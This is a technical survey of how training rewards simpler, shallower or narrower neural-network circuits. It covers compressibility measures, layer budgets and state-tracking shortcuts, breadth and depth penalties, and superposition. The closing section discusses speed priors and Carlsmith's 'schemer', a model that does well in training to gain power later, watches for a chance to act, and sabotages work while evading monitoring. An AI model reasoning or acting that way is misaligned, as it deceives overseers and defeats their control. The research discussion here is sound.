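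Researchers tested Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they took copies saved between training steps 2,000 and 90,000 and rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels. They recorded the smallest number of levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Within each model, copies with a higher estimated λ needed more levels. Over selected ranges of training steps, a straight line relating the two explained at least 98 per cent of the variation.

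This is good evidence that the estimates contain information about compressibility, but it doesn't confirm the formula for b. The formula applies to very small ε. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1 and λ/d is at most ½, so the leading term predicts no more than half a bit per weight. Urdshals and colleagues also left some copies out of the fits.

Training time is a bigger complication because both the estimated λ and the number of levels generally rose during training. Plotting the number of levels against training step therefore gives similar curves. Two steadily increasing quantities will correlate strongly even if neither explains the other. A stricter test would compare models with the same loss and training time but different values of λ.

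The agreement was also weaker for other types of compression. When the researchers lowered the rank of the weight matrices, models with a higher λ mostly tolerated less compression, but the relationship levelled off late in the largest model's training. The results of removing attention heads were so irregular that the researchers didn't compare them with λ.

### Algorithmic complexity and rank

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, used a different code to track transformers learning arithmetic modulo 97. They sorted the weights of each layer into four equal groups by value and replaced every weight with its group number. They then divided each matrix into 4 × 4 blocks and looked up each block's complexity in a table. Other researchers had built the table by running huge numbers of tiny programs and recording how often each pattern appeared. Patterns that short programs often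 produce count as simple.

The total description length is the sum, over distinct blocks, of each block's complexity plus log₂ of its number of copies, so repeating a block adds little. If each block has a complexity of 20 bits, 16 different blocks take 320 bits, but 16 copies of one block take 20 + log₂ 16 = 24 bits.

In a 48-layer transformer, this complexity stayed high while the network memorised, fell sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as the network began to generalise, and was lowest at step 100,000. It stayed high in networks trained on random answers. Randomly rearranging the weights of a network that had generalised returned the complexity almost to its starting value. The measure therefore depends on how the weights are arranged, and shrinking all the weights by the same factor wouldn't change it.

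Zhang and colleagues also tracked the nuclear norm and the *stable rank*, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with three singular values of 3 has a nuclear norm of 9 and a stable rank of 3. If two of them fall to 0.3, the nuclear norm is 3.6 and the stable rank is 1.02. Halving every weight would halve the nuclear norm but leave the stable rank and the block complexity unchanged, so one measure can fall without the others.

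In the experiment, all three measures fell at about the time the network generalised. The paper plots them on normalised scales and gives no correlation coefficient, so the results show that the changes had similar timing but not how closely their sizes match. A single abrupt transition is also weak evidence that the measures agree in general, because many properties of a network change during such a transition. Whether the measures would rank two generalising circuits in the same order remains untested.

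There are two reasons to treat these results as preliminary. Unlike DeMoss and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues don't require the network to keep working after they replace its weights with group numbers, so the code may omit details that the network needs. The preprint also attributes its layer-by-layer results to a 12-layer model that isn't in its list of experimental settings.

### Does the answer depend on the code?

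A measured description length depends on the code used. The parity lookup table took 9.4 million bits as a list of parameters but a few lines as a program. DeMoss and colleagues found a similar problem in trained networks. Rounding without the low-rank step produced files about twice as large as the full method did, and the file sizes did not show the rise and fall in networks trained on addition and subtraction with weight decay.

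Using the same code for every network removes some of this problem. If two networks compress to 30 and 20 kilobytes, including a 5-kilobyte decompression program raises the totals to 35 and 25 but leaves the difference at 10. The ranking could still be wrong, because the size of a compressed file is only an upper bound on the description length. A short program might generate the weights in the 30-kilobyte file through a pattern that bzip2 does not exploit, and a better code might reduce them to 10 kilobytes.

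A short compressed file proves that the rounded network has a short description, but a long one may only mean that the compressor missed a regularity. The low complexity after grokking is therefore more certain than the high complexity before it.

Networks trained on random answers can be used to check the high values. Zhang and colleagues trained on 4,704 pairs, and that many random answers modulo 97 would contain about 31,000 bits. Like the coin-flip answers for 16-bit strings, these random answers can almost never be shortened, so a network that reproduces them exactly must contain about 31,000 bits under any code. A network that memorises real sums has no such minimum, because a short program can generate all the answers.

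Comparisons are also more convincing when they hold under several codes. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of groups and the size of the blocks, which changed the totals but not when they fell. DeMoss and colleagues found the rise and fall at several tolerances. A very different code could still reverse the order, but both tests make it less likely that the pattern comes from one arbitrary setting.

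Comparisons between training methods need more care if one method directly reduces what the code measures. DeMoss and colleagues designed a regulariser that adds noise to the weights and penalises high effective rank. Networks trained with it were the most compressible, but the compressor relied on rounding and low-rank approximation, so part of their advantage may be specific to this code.

The local learning coefficient, λ, doesn't require a compressor, but it depends on the architecture, the data and the loss function. The two-part code of Urdshals and colleagues gives the shortest descriptions to functions that take up the most volume in the chosen network's weight space. Two solutions in the same architecture can be compared this way. A lookup table in a shallow network and a program in a looped one have different weight spaces, so a lower λ for one doesn't show that its function is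 simpler under a common code.

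## What does a fixed number of layers reward?

An ordinary transformer has to finish each forward pass within a fixed number of layers, its *layer budget*, which the designer chooses before training. In a looped network, neither the norm nor the description length limits the number of steps.

### How to count serial depth

The budget is a number of layers, but one layer can contain much more serial work than another. The toy network with two hidden layers of four units has a depth of at most 9 under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' step-counting rule. The table shows how this bound changes when both hidden layers get wider.

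| Units per hidden layer | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 12 | 11 | 25 |

The first layer always takes 2 steps because each of its units has only one input. Each unit in a later layer adds up one product for every unit in the previous layer, which takes two rounds of addition for 4 products, three for 8 and ten for 1,024. Widening the network 256 times, from 4 units per layer to 1,024, therefore less than triples its depth.

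Longer texts add depth in the same way, because attention sums over tokens. For the smallest Gemma 3 model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues examined, the bound is 4,370 + 8·log₂T steps for a text of T tokens. Lengthening the text from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens raises the bound only from 4,450 to 4,490 steps.

These bounds also depend on how carefully the steps are arranged. Adding six products takes three rounds, and adding a bias afterwards takes a fourth. But three rounds can sum as many as eight numbers, so the bias can be included with the products without adding depth. The automatic calculator that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published misses savings like this, and its bounds for Gemma 3 are 27 to 29 per cent higher than those they worked out by hand.

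Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that a similar count correlates strongly with the number of layers across openly available models, with some exceptions. The number of weights is a less reliable guide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tested a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative MLPs in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. It used about as many weights per token as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but the calculator's bound for it was 4,096 steps, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models probably have less serial depth than dense ones. However, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, report a higher bound for a mixture-of-experts Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights (21,235) than for a dense one with 31 billion (13,750).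 These are all upper bounds, so the true depths could rank differently.

The count rises much further if a network feeds its hidden states back into its first layer. An ordinary language model feeds back only the token it has just written, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues end the path at each written token because people can read the token. If the model feeds back its hidden state instead, the path continues, and 100 such passes give roughly 100 times the depth.

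A real example is DiffusionGemma, which refines a block of text over as many as 48 passes. Engels and colleagues calculate a bound of 608,016 steps for it, 28.6 times the bound for the Gemma 4 model it is based on. If the states between passes also count as readable, the bound falls to 23,571. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 passes, so its typical depth is about a third of 608,016.

### A limit instead of a price

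Unlike weight decay, a layer budget has no effect on a circuit that fits within it. We can write this as a minimum under a constraint. Let C(L) be the lowest cost of a circuit that does the task in at most L layers, where cost means the norm or anything else that training penalises. Allowing another layer adds circuits to choose from and removes none, so C(L) never rises as L grows. The value of one more layer is

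C(L) − C(L+1)

An extra layer reduces the squared norm only if the circuit with the smallest squared norm needs that layer. For example, when computing the parity of 16 bits, going from one layer to two lowered the squared norm from 1,557 to 215, but replacing the four-layer tree with the fifteen-layer chain did not lower it.

When the number of layers is a constraint, it also affects where computations have to happen. Suppose a twelve-layer network has to find one fact, which takes five layers, and then use it to find a second, which takes another five. The first search has to finish by layer 7 for the second to finish by layer 12. In a ten-layer network, the first search has to start in layer 1 and finish by layer 5. A result that no other computation uses can be produced as late as the last layer.

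Results that later steps depend on are most useful when they are computed in early layers. In a 12-layer network, a result computed by layer 3 can feed nine more layers, while one computed by layer 11 can feed only one. This advantage comes from the order of the layers, so it holds whatever optimiser or penalty the designer uses. Each layer also has limited width, so the early ones may not have room for every circuit that would benefit from them.

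Weight decay can still penalize depth indirectly, because every extra step in a network without loops needs its own weights. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) describes another mechanism. The residual stream grows as each layer adds its output, so a later layer has to write a larger output to have the same relative effect. If the stream is ten times as large, a ReLU unit needs outgoing weights ten times as large, and by the 2pq formula its minimum squared norm is also ten times as large. Weight decay should therefore discourage circuits from writing important results late. Csordás and colleagues found that later layers do contribute relatively less, but this doesn't establish that weight decay is the cause.

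### Shortcuts through long calculations

A layer budget binds most clearly on tasks that seem to need many steps in sequence. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied systems that move between a fixed set of states, known as finite automata. The state q after input number t is

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

where σ_t is the input and δ is a table that gives the next state. As an example, suppose a piece moves left or right along a row of three squares and stays where it is if it hits a wall. A transformer could use one layer for each move, but then 100 moves would take 100 layers.

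The network can instead combine moves before computing where the piece is. A move to the right takes squares 1, 2 and 3 to squares 2, 3 and 3. A move to the left takes them to 1, 1 and 2. Right followed by left takes them to 1, 2 and 2, and the network can treat this combination as a single move. After one layer, each position in the sequence can hold the combined effect of the last 2 moves. After two layers it can hold that of the last 4, and after seven layers that of the last 128.

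This reduces depth but increases work. A network that works step by step needs 100 table lookups to find the piece's position after each of 100 moves. The layered method combines 573 pairs of tables, and each pair takes three lookups, one for each starting square. That makes 1,719 lookups, so the layered method is about 14 times shallower but does about 17 times as much work.

Liu and colleagues call a solution a *shortcut* if its depth grows more slowly than the number of inputs, T. They prove the following bounds for transformers.

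| Task | Layers needed | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Any finite automaton | grows in proportion to log T | MLP width grows with the square of the number of states |
| Any *solvable* automaton, built from memory cells and counters that wrap around | independent of T | can grow extremely fast with the number of states |
| Moving along a row with walls | 2 | MLP width grows with T |
| Parity | 1 | MLP width grows with T |

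The two-layer solution for the row requires a special pooling operation. The one-layer solution for parity uses attention to count the ones and an MLP to decide whether the count is odd. The width of this solution grows, which is probably why it doesn't contradict Kozachinskiy and Steifer's proof that transformers need at least two layers for parity.

A depth that is independent of T can still be large. The general bound for solvable automata grows as |Q|²·log|Q|, where |Q| is the number of states. For ten states this is about 330, while the bound for the method that works for every automaton grows as log₂ T, which is about 7 at T = 100. Ignoring the constants in both formulas, the method that works for every automaton guarantees a smaller depth at any realistic length.

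Some automata probably have no solution of fixed depth. One example tracks five objects as they change places. If a transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width and precision could do this for sequences of any length, two classes of problems that most complexity theorists believe are different would be the same. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides such tasks more finely. Its easiest class allows the system to store each value only once, and the next allows it to overwrite values. A harder class allows limited interaction between variables, and the hardest has no restrictions.

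To test whether training produces shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, at least one network reached more than 99 per cent accuracy on new sequences of the same length. The more complex automata needed more layers. These figures come from the best of 20 runs. Training was often unstable, and some networks got worse after they had learned the task.

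A network with 16 layers can't process 100 inputs in sequence if each input needs its own layer. These experiments therefore show that training can find a shallow method when a deep one doesn't fit, but not that it tends to find the shallow method when both fit.

To study the methods that networks learn, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow three or five objects through 100 rearrangements. Most of the experiments used a Pythia model with 12 layers. If the model worked step by step, each layer would make the correct arrangement readable at one more position in the sequence. If it combined rearrangements in pairs, the number of such positions would double with each layer. They found that the number roughly doubled, and replacing parts of the models' activations gave matching results.

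The networks used one of two versions of this method. Some combined whole rearrangements from the start. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which takes only a few layers, and then found the rest of the answer by combining pairs. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step tracking. They caution that their tests can rule out a method but can't prove which one a network uses.

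With three objects, an even shallower method exists. Every rearrangement is a rotation, a swap or a combination of the two. A network can find whether the number of swaps before each rotation is odd or even, then add up the rotations, counting a rotation backwards if that number is odd. This takes a fixed number of layers for a sequence of any length, but the networks didn't learn it. So training doesn't always find the method whose depth grows most slowly, although the difference may be small at 100 steps, where combining pairs takes only seven layers.

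The number of layers also didn't determine which of the two versions a network learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between them. Pythia models already trained on ordinary text usually combined whole rearrangements, while those without that training usually started with parity. Sometimes changing only the order of the training data changed the result. Networks that combined whole rearrangements tended to learn faster and to work on longer sequences.

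Shortcuts can fail on inputs that differ from the training data. In Liu and colleagues' parity experiments, half the bits were ones on average, so a string of 100 bits nearly always had between 35 and 65 ones. Accuracy fell on strings with unusual counts, as expected if the MLP had learned the right answer only for the counts it had seen. It also fell on longer strings. Recurrent networks, which update a running state, had neither problem. Transformers avoided both problems when the researchers trained them to write down intermediate states, which lets a calculation continue over many forward passes, and to concentrate on recent states.

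### When the first answer arrives too late

Language models face a similar problem when one fact depends on another. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied unfinished sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify John Lennon before it can find Yoko Ono. The researchers excluded cases where the model gave the right answer even when the prompt left out either the song's title or the word "performer", since it might have been guessing.

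To find the layer at which each name became available, the researchers copied a hidden state from one layer into a different prompt, which led the model to describe the person or thing the state represented. The table gives the average layer at which this first worked. The last column covers questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each half separately.

| Model | Layers | First name found, correct answers | First name found, wrong answers | Final name found, correct answers | Wrong answers that back-patching could correct |
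|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 62% |

*Back-patching* means taking a hidden state from a later layer, putting it into an earlier layer at the same position in the sentence, and running the model from there, so that the state goes through some layers a second time. The percentages in the table are for back-patching at the last token of the question. If the results for the last token of the song's title are included, the range is 32 to 66 per cent.

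Biran and colleagues suggest that a model can fail because it finds the first name only after the layers that store the second fact. The back-patching results are good evidence that earlier layers contain something useful that later ones lack. But a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 40-layer model has hundreds of pairs. The percentages therefore measure how many failures back-patching could fix with the right pair of layers, not how often a practical method would fix them.

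The evidence on timing is weaker. In four of the six models, the first name appeared later when the answer was wrong, though by only 0.2 layers in one of them. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier. The method also failed to find the first name in many cases where the final answer was correct, and the averages leave those cases out.

When Llama 3 70B answered correctly, the final name appeared on average at about layer 31 of 80, so nearly 50 layers remained. The models seem to run short of layers that can look up the required fact, rather than of layers in general. A network could solve this by storing the same facts in both early and late layers, but that would take more weights. A layer budget can therefore make a network store information twice, and it doesn't penalise the extra weights.

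Sharing the same weights across layers should avoid the duplication, because a fact stored once is available at every depth. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such transformers on two-step questions. They found that the networks used the same sequence of internal steps for familiar kinds of questions before and after grokking. They suggest that long training mainly connects memorised facts to this existing sequence. Even after this training, the networks had limited success in applying the sequence to new facts, so sharing weights doesn't ensure that a network can combine any two facts it learns.

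### Layers that networks leave unused

Other studies suggest that networks often have more layers than they use. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, 2022) proposes that ordinary training favours solutions with low *effective depth*. To measure this, the researchers average a layer's outputs for each class of training images, then assign every image to the class with the nearest average. The effective depth is the first layer at which this rule makes almost no mistakes on those images.

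Galanti and colleagues trained convolutional networks of different depths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using gradient descent with weight decay. In networks with eight or more hidden layers, the simple rule was almost perfect from the eighth layer onwards. They describe these networks as having an effective depth of about 7, which hardly changed when they added more layers.

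Wrong labels increased the effective depth of a ten-layer network trained on handwritten digits. With the simple rule allowed 1 per cent error, the effective depth was 5 when all the labels were correct and 10 when 2 per cent of them were random. Memorising exceptions may take more depth when layers are narrow. A lookup table can memorise them in a single layer, but that layer must be very wide, and this network had only 50 channels per layer.

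A constant effective depth is weaker evidence of a preference for shallow circuits than it appears. Galanti and colleagues point out that it isn't necessarily the smallest depth that would work. Effective depth also marks the layer where the classes become easy to separate, not where useful computation ends. In their experiments, later layers continued to separate the classes more clearly, including for images the networks hadn't seen. If training improves every layer at once, the classes may become separable as early as possible even without pressure to finish early.

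Csordás and colleagues found that the role of layers in language models changes about halfway through the network. They removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 70B and measured how this affected later layers and the output. Removing a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed or on the prediction of later tokens. But it affected the prediction of the current token about as much as removing an earlier layer did. The second half therefore seems to adjust the probabilities of possible next tokens without computing much that later layers use.

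Csordás and colleagues found no sign that harder problems used more of the model's depth. They calculated an average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect on later predictions. It didn't rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. But they used only 20 examples at each level, and such an average could hide important work done by a few layers, so the result doesn't rule out some extra depth on harder questions.

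They also compared two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, by predicting the larger model's hidden states from the smaller's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. But the match is only approximate, and the larger model could still do some new computation that the comparison misses.

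In small networks that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch only on mathematics, by contrast, later steps of a calculation used later layers. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a design that shares weights between layers. Networks also used more layers on the answer when they weren't trained to predict the question, which is mostly unpredictable. On one test with longer calculations than those in training, this change raised MoEUT's accuracy from 36 to 63 per cent, and an ordinary transformer's from 41 to 48. Its effect on how many layers the networks used is less certain, because the researchers examined only four examples.

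### Do these findings conflict?

Most of these results are compatible because the fixed number of layers is a constraint on some tasks and not on others. A network with 12 layers can't follow 100 rearrangements one by one, so it needs a shallower method. Most tokens in ordinary text probably don't depend on such long calculations. Once a model has computed what it can about the next token, using the remaining layers to adjust the probabilities still lowers the loss. In the mathematics experiments, changing what the network had to predict changed how it used the same number of layers.

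The results on factual questions fit this explanation too. Llama 3 70B usually found both names in its first half, and Csordás and colleagues found that the second half of a similar model computed little that later steps could use. If few training examples need a second lookup, storing many facts again in late layers would use a lot of weights for a small improvement. So a model can have dozens of layers left but none suited to continuing a calculation.

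The results for the image networks and the Qwen models are harder to reconcile. Extra layers left the effective depth of the image networks nearly unchanged, but the computation in the larger Qwen model seems to have stretched to fill the available layers. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since an image classifier can fit its training labels almost perfectly, while a language model can nearly always improve its probabilities a little. The measurements also differ. The one for image networks finds the first layer with a nearly correct answer, while the one for Qwen matches hidden states throughout two models. A limit on the number of layers doesn't by itself predict either pattern, because it doesn't affect how a network distributes a computation that already fits.

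A direct test would train networks only on sequences short enough for both methods to fit, such as 10 rearrangements in a network with 24 layers. Li and colleagues' networks could have handled their shortest sequences step by step, but they were also trained on long ones, which required a shallower method. If networks trained only on short sequences still combined rearrangements in pairs, something other than the layer limit would have to explain it. If they worked step by step, the layer limit would explain the shortcuts better than a general preference for low depth.

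## Does training reward fewer operations or narrower circuits?

Even if training turns out to favor low depth in general, it cannot directly favor fewer operations in a standard dense network. Such a network, like the toy network, performs the same operations however few of them a circuit needs, so the slope of the operation count with respect to the weights is zero everywhere. Adding a penalty on FLOPs would raise the loss by the same amount for every setting of the weights, which would leave the gradient, and therefore training, unchanged.

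A circuit that needs fewer operations can still have an indirect advantage. In an ordinary transformer, each weight in a layer takes part in one multiplication per token, so a circuit that needs fewer multiplications also needs fewer weights. Weight decay may favour it for that reason, and other circuits can use the weights it leaves free. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later, discusses the second effect. Carlsmith finds it the most compelling reason to think that training favours algorithms with few parameters, because the freed parameters can increase the model's reward elsewhere.

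In a looped network, by contrast, fewer passes save operations without freeing a single weight.

### Designs in which the amount of computation varies

With *early exit*, a network can output a prediction from an intermediate layer when the confidence score there is high enough. If 60 per cent of inputs exit a 12-layer network at layer 4 and the rest use all 12 layers, the average input uses 7.2 layers. But exits added only after training save computation without affecting which circuits formed. Training rewards the saving only if the loss includes a penalty for computation.

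*Learned halting* penalizes computation steps during training. In adaptive computation time (ACT), a method for networks that repeat a step, a small unit produces a halting probability after each repetition, and the network stops when the probabilities add up to almost 1. If they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, it stops after the third step. The penalty is N + R, where N is the number of steps and R is the part of the total probability left for the last one, here 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Because N changes in jumps, it has no useful slope, and gradient descent can act only through R. Raising the first probability from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers R to 0.5, and enough such changes remove a whole step.

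Language models that write out their reasoning can vary how much they compute by writing more or less text. Each token takes another forward pass, so a penalty on length is close to a penalty on FLOPs. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and each token reduces the reward by 0.0001. Writing another 1,000 tokens then increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. The length penalty does not penalize computation within each pass.

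### Separate prices on breadth, depth and time

Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, penalized the use of three resources at once. They trained 1,273 small image networks, mostly on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each network had six layers with 48 *channels* per layer and ran for five time steps. A channel records how strongly one pattern appears at each place in the image, and the number of channels per layer is the network's width. At every step, each layer combined signals from the layer below, its own previous state and the previous state of the layer above. The network could read an answer from any layer at any step, and its final prediction was a weighted average over the five steps.

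The training loss was

total loss = task loss + λ_breadth · B + λ_depth · D + λ_time · T

The researchers scaled the task loss so that guessing gives a loss of 1. The breadth cost B and the depth cost D both depend on the size w̄ of each channel's incoming weights, which is the mean absolute weight from each source, added up over the sources:

B = average over all channels of β_k · w̄, with β_k proportional to (k/48)⁴

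D = average over all channels of δ_i · w̄, with δ_i proportional to (i/6)⁴

Here k is a channel's rank when the channels in its layer are in order from largest to smallest, and i is the number of its layer. The coefficients average 1 in both cases. The time cost is

T = sum over the steps t of (share of the prediction taken from step t) · t/4

With λ_time = 0.2, relying entirely on the fifth step instead of the first would therefore add 0.2 to the loss.

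B and D both penalize absolute weights rather than counting channels or layers, and they differ only in their coefficients. D penalizes a weight 1,296 times as heavily in layer 6 as in layer 1, and B penalizes a layer's 48th channel 16 times as heavily as an equally large 24th channel. The table compares two networks that each have 72 active channels with w̄ = 1. One has 36 channels in each of the first two layers, and the other has 12 in each of the six layers. The values are sums over channels, before averaging.

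| Penalty | 2 layers of 36 channels | 6 layers of 12 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Same coefficient for every channel | 72 | 72 |
| Breadth coefficients | 23.2 | 0.33 |
| Depth coefficients | 1.6 | 72 |

An ordinary L1 penalty favors neither the deep network nor the shallow one. With the breadth coefficients, the penalty is about 70 times smaller for the deep network, and with the depth coefficients, it is about 45 times smaller for the shallow one. The same kind of weight penalty can therefore reward either low depth or low width, depending on the coefficients the designer chooses.

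A penalty on weight size also has a loophole, similar to the rescaling of a ReLU unit. A network could make a channel's incoming weights tiny and enlarge the weights that read from it. The channel would then look unused but still carry its signal. Butkus and colleagues closed this loophole by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the activations. If a network shrinks a signal from 1 to 0.01 and later multiplies it by 100, it also multiplies the noise by 100, which drowns out the signal. Ordinary weight decay limited the size of the weights that read out the answer.

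To measure how much of each network was in use, the researchers removed every channel whose w̄ fell below a threshold, and searched for the highest threshold that kept 98 per cent of the accuracy above chance. For a network with 88 per cent accuracy on ten classes, accuracy had to stay above 86.4 per cent. Depth is the number of layers with any channels left, and breadth is the average number of channels left in those layers. Using 95 or 99 per cent instead changed average breadth by less than one channel and average depth by less than half a layer.

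Raising λ_breadth from 0 to 10,000 lowered average breadth from 33 channels to 7, and raising λ_depth over the same range lowered depth from six layers to two. Shallow, wide networks could reach about the same accuracy as deep, narrow ones. Among networks with at least 70 per cent accuracy, 32 were *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other network in the group used less of one of the three resources without using more of another. They ranged from 7 to 40 channels, two to six layers and 1.1 to 4.9 time steps. At 85 per cent accuracy, 18 networks remained, and none had fewer than 21 channels or three layers, so the resources are less interchangeable as the task gets more demanding.

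Small networks benefited most from extra time. Raising λ_time from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy only from 88 to 85 per cent when breadth and depth were unpenalised, but from 54 to 38 per cent when both were penalised most heavily. For the same average time, the networks also performed better when the time could vary from image to image. When the researchers covered a fifth of each image, which they had not done in training, the average time rose as expected, but only very slightly, from 2.73 to 2.87 steps, while accuracy fell from 87.2 to 67.7 per cent.

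Two equally accurate circuits can work differently. Shallow networks tended to make different mistakes from deep ones, while networks with different time penalties made much the same mistakes. Penalizing depth may therefore change the method a network uses, rather than only making the same method more efficient.

None of this training saved any operations. Every network ran all its channels, layers and steps on every image, and "time used" measured only how far the prediction relied on later steps. The savings come when someone removes the unused parts. A connection between two layers of 48 channels takes 20,736 multiplications at each position in the image, while one between two layers of 7 channels takes 441. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) had pointed out that nobody knew how to vary the size of a running network smoothly enough for gradient descent. The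 method avoids this problem by keeping the size fixed during training and changing only the weights.

The networks trained without a depth penalty are the best guide to ordinary training. All of them used all six layers, whatever the strength of the breadth penalty. They were trained with ordinary weight decay, so weight decay alone didn't cause them to leave layers unused. The experiment used small image networks of one design, so we can't assume that breadth, depth and time would trade off at similar rates in large language models.

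### Width as a shared resource

Ordinary training has no term like B in its loss, but a wide circuit still leaves less room for other circuits, because they all share the network's dimensions. A deep circuit doesn't leave other circuits with fewer layers, since two circuits can both run through all 12 layers of a network.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this sharing in a network that has to squeeze a list of features x into a smaller number of dimensions and then reconstruct it:

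h = Wx, output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Features differ in *importance* (the weight of their errors in the loss) and *sparsity* (the probability that they are zero). With five features and two dimensions, the network represented more features as sparsity increased. When the features were usually active, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, the four most important shared the two dimensions as pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, the network represented all five as the corners of a pentagon.

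Suppose two equally important features have to fit in one dimension. Each is active with probability p, independently of the other, and has a random strength between 0 and 1 when active. The network can leave one out and always output its average, or it can give them the directions +1 and −1, so that the outputs are relu(x₁ − x₂) and relu(x₂ − x₁). These outputs are correct whenever at most one feature is active. When both are active, each output is too small by the strength of the weaker feature. Leaving one out gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4, and sharing the dimension gives p²/3.

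| Probability p that a feature is active | Loss if one feature is left out | Loss if the features share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.213 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing is better when p, the probability that each feature is active, is below 4/7, or about 0.57. Interference requires both features to be active, which happens with probability p², while leaving a feature out does harm whenever that feature is active. If errors on the second feature count only a tenth as much, the threshold drops to 0.16, because above that sharing does too much damage to the more important feature.

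The pentagon adds another kind of interference. If one feature is active with strength 1, the two opposite corners receive a signal of −0.81, which the ReLU removes, but the two neighbours receive +0.31. A negative bias can remove this false signal too, though it also weakens the true signals. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks.

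Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, worked out what happens with many more features. Their main example has 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 are active on average. In a narrow network, training splits the features into two groups, although they are statistically identical. One group gets directions of normal length, and the other gets almost nothing. As the network gets wider the first group grows, until at some *critical width* it includes every feature. This width grows roughly in proportion to

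A · log(n/A)

where n is the number of features and A the average number active at once. For the main example, the expression is about 265, and the actual width differs from it by a constant factor.

The value of extra width changes at this point. Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from features that the network leaves out, and a slightly wider network is only slightly better. Well above it, the loss is roughly proportional to

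A² · log(n/A) / (n · m)

where m is the width. Doubling the width therefore halves the loss, and doubling the number of active features makes it about 3.5 times as large in the main example. When some features occur more often than others, the frequent ones get directions first and take up more of the space.

Under the formula for the noise, the variance is proportional to the number of active features, so each circuit adds noise to the others. In a network of width 1,000 that represents all 10,000 features, with 50 active at once, the noise on each feature has a standard deviation of about a quarter, compared with an average strength of 1 for an active feature. A circuit that keeps ten extra features active raises the variance by a fifth for every feature in the network. A circuit that does the same job with two extra features raises it by only 4 per cent.

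Training rewards narrow circuits even without an explicit penalty, because interference raises the loss on the data. But it rewards circuits that run rarely just as much. A circuit with ten intermediate results that runs on one input in a hundred adds 0.1 active features on average, half as many as a circuit with a single result that runs on one input in five. Interference therefore tracks average activity more closely than width. This conclusion comes from a model that only stores and reconstructs independent features. Real circuits also compute with their features, and those features tend to occur together, which would make interference more frequent.

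Interference can also make a network easier to fool. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested this in the same kind of model, with 100 features in 20 hidden units. Changing the amount of superposition changed how well the network resisted small, deliberately harmful changes to its input, and training for this resistance changed the amount of superposition. Width should therefore be more useful in networks that have to withstand attacks. The overlap also creates useless connections between features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider these connections a central obstacle to understanding a network's circuits in general, rather than its behaviour on one example.

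### Speed priors and the cost of extra reasoning

Whether training penalises unnecessary computation has mattered most in a debate about deceptive AI systems. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) sets out the basic idea. A program that only pretends to be good has to spend computation on planning the deception, so a training process that favours programs with less computation might avoid producing one. This preference is called a *speed prior* or *speed bias*.

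Carlsmith uses the term *schemer* for a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later, and he lists the additional reasoning such a model needs. It has to work out that doing well in training serves its later goals, and keep checking whether the time has come to act on them. If it also sabotages its work in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught. He thinks the first step may be easy, but that the checking could take considerable effort if people monitor the model closely and set traps for it.

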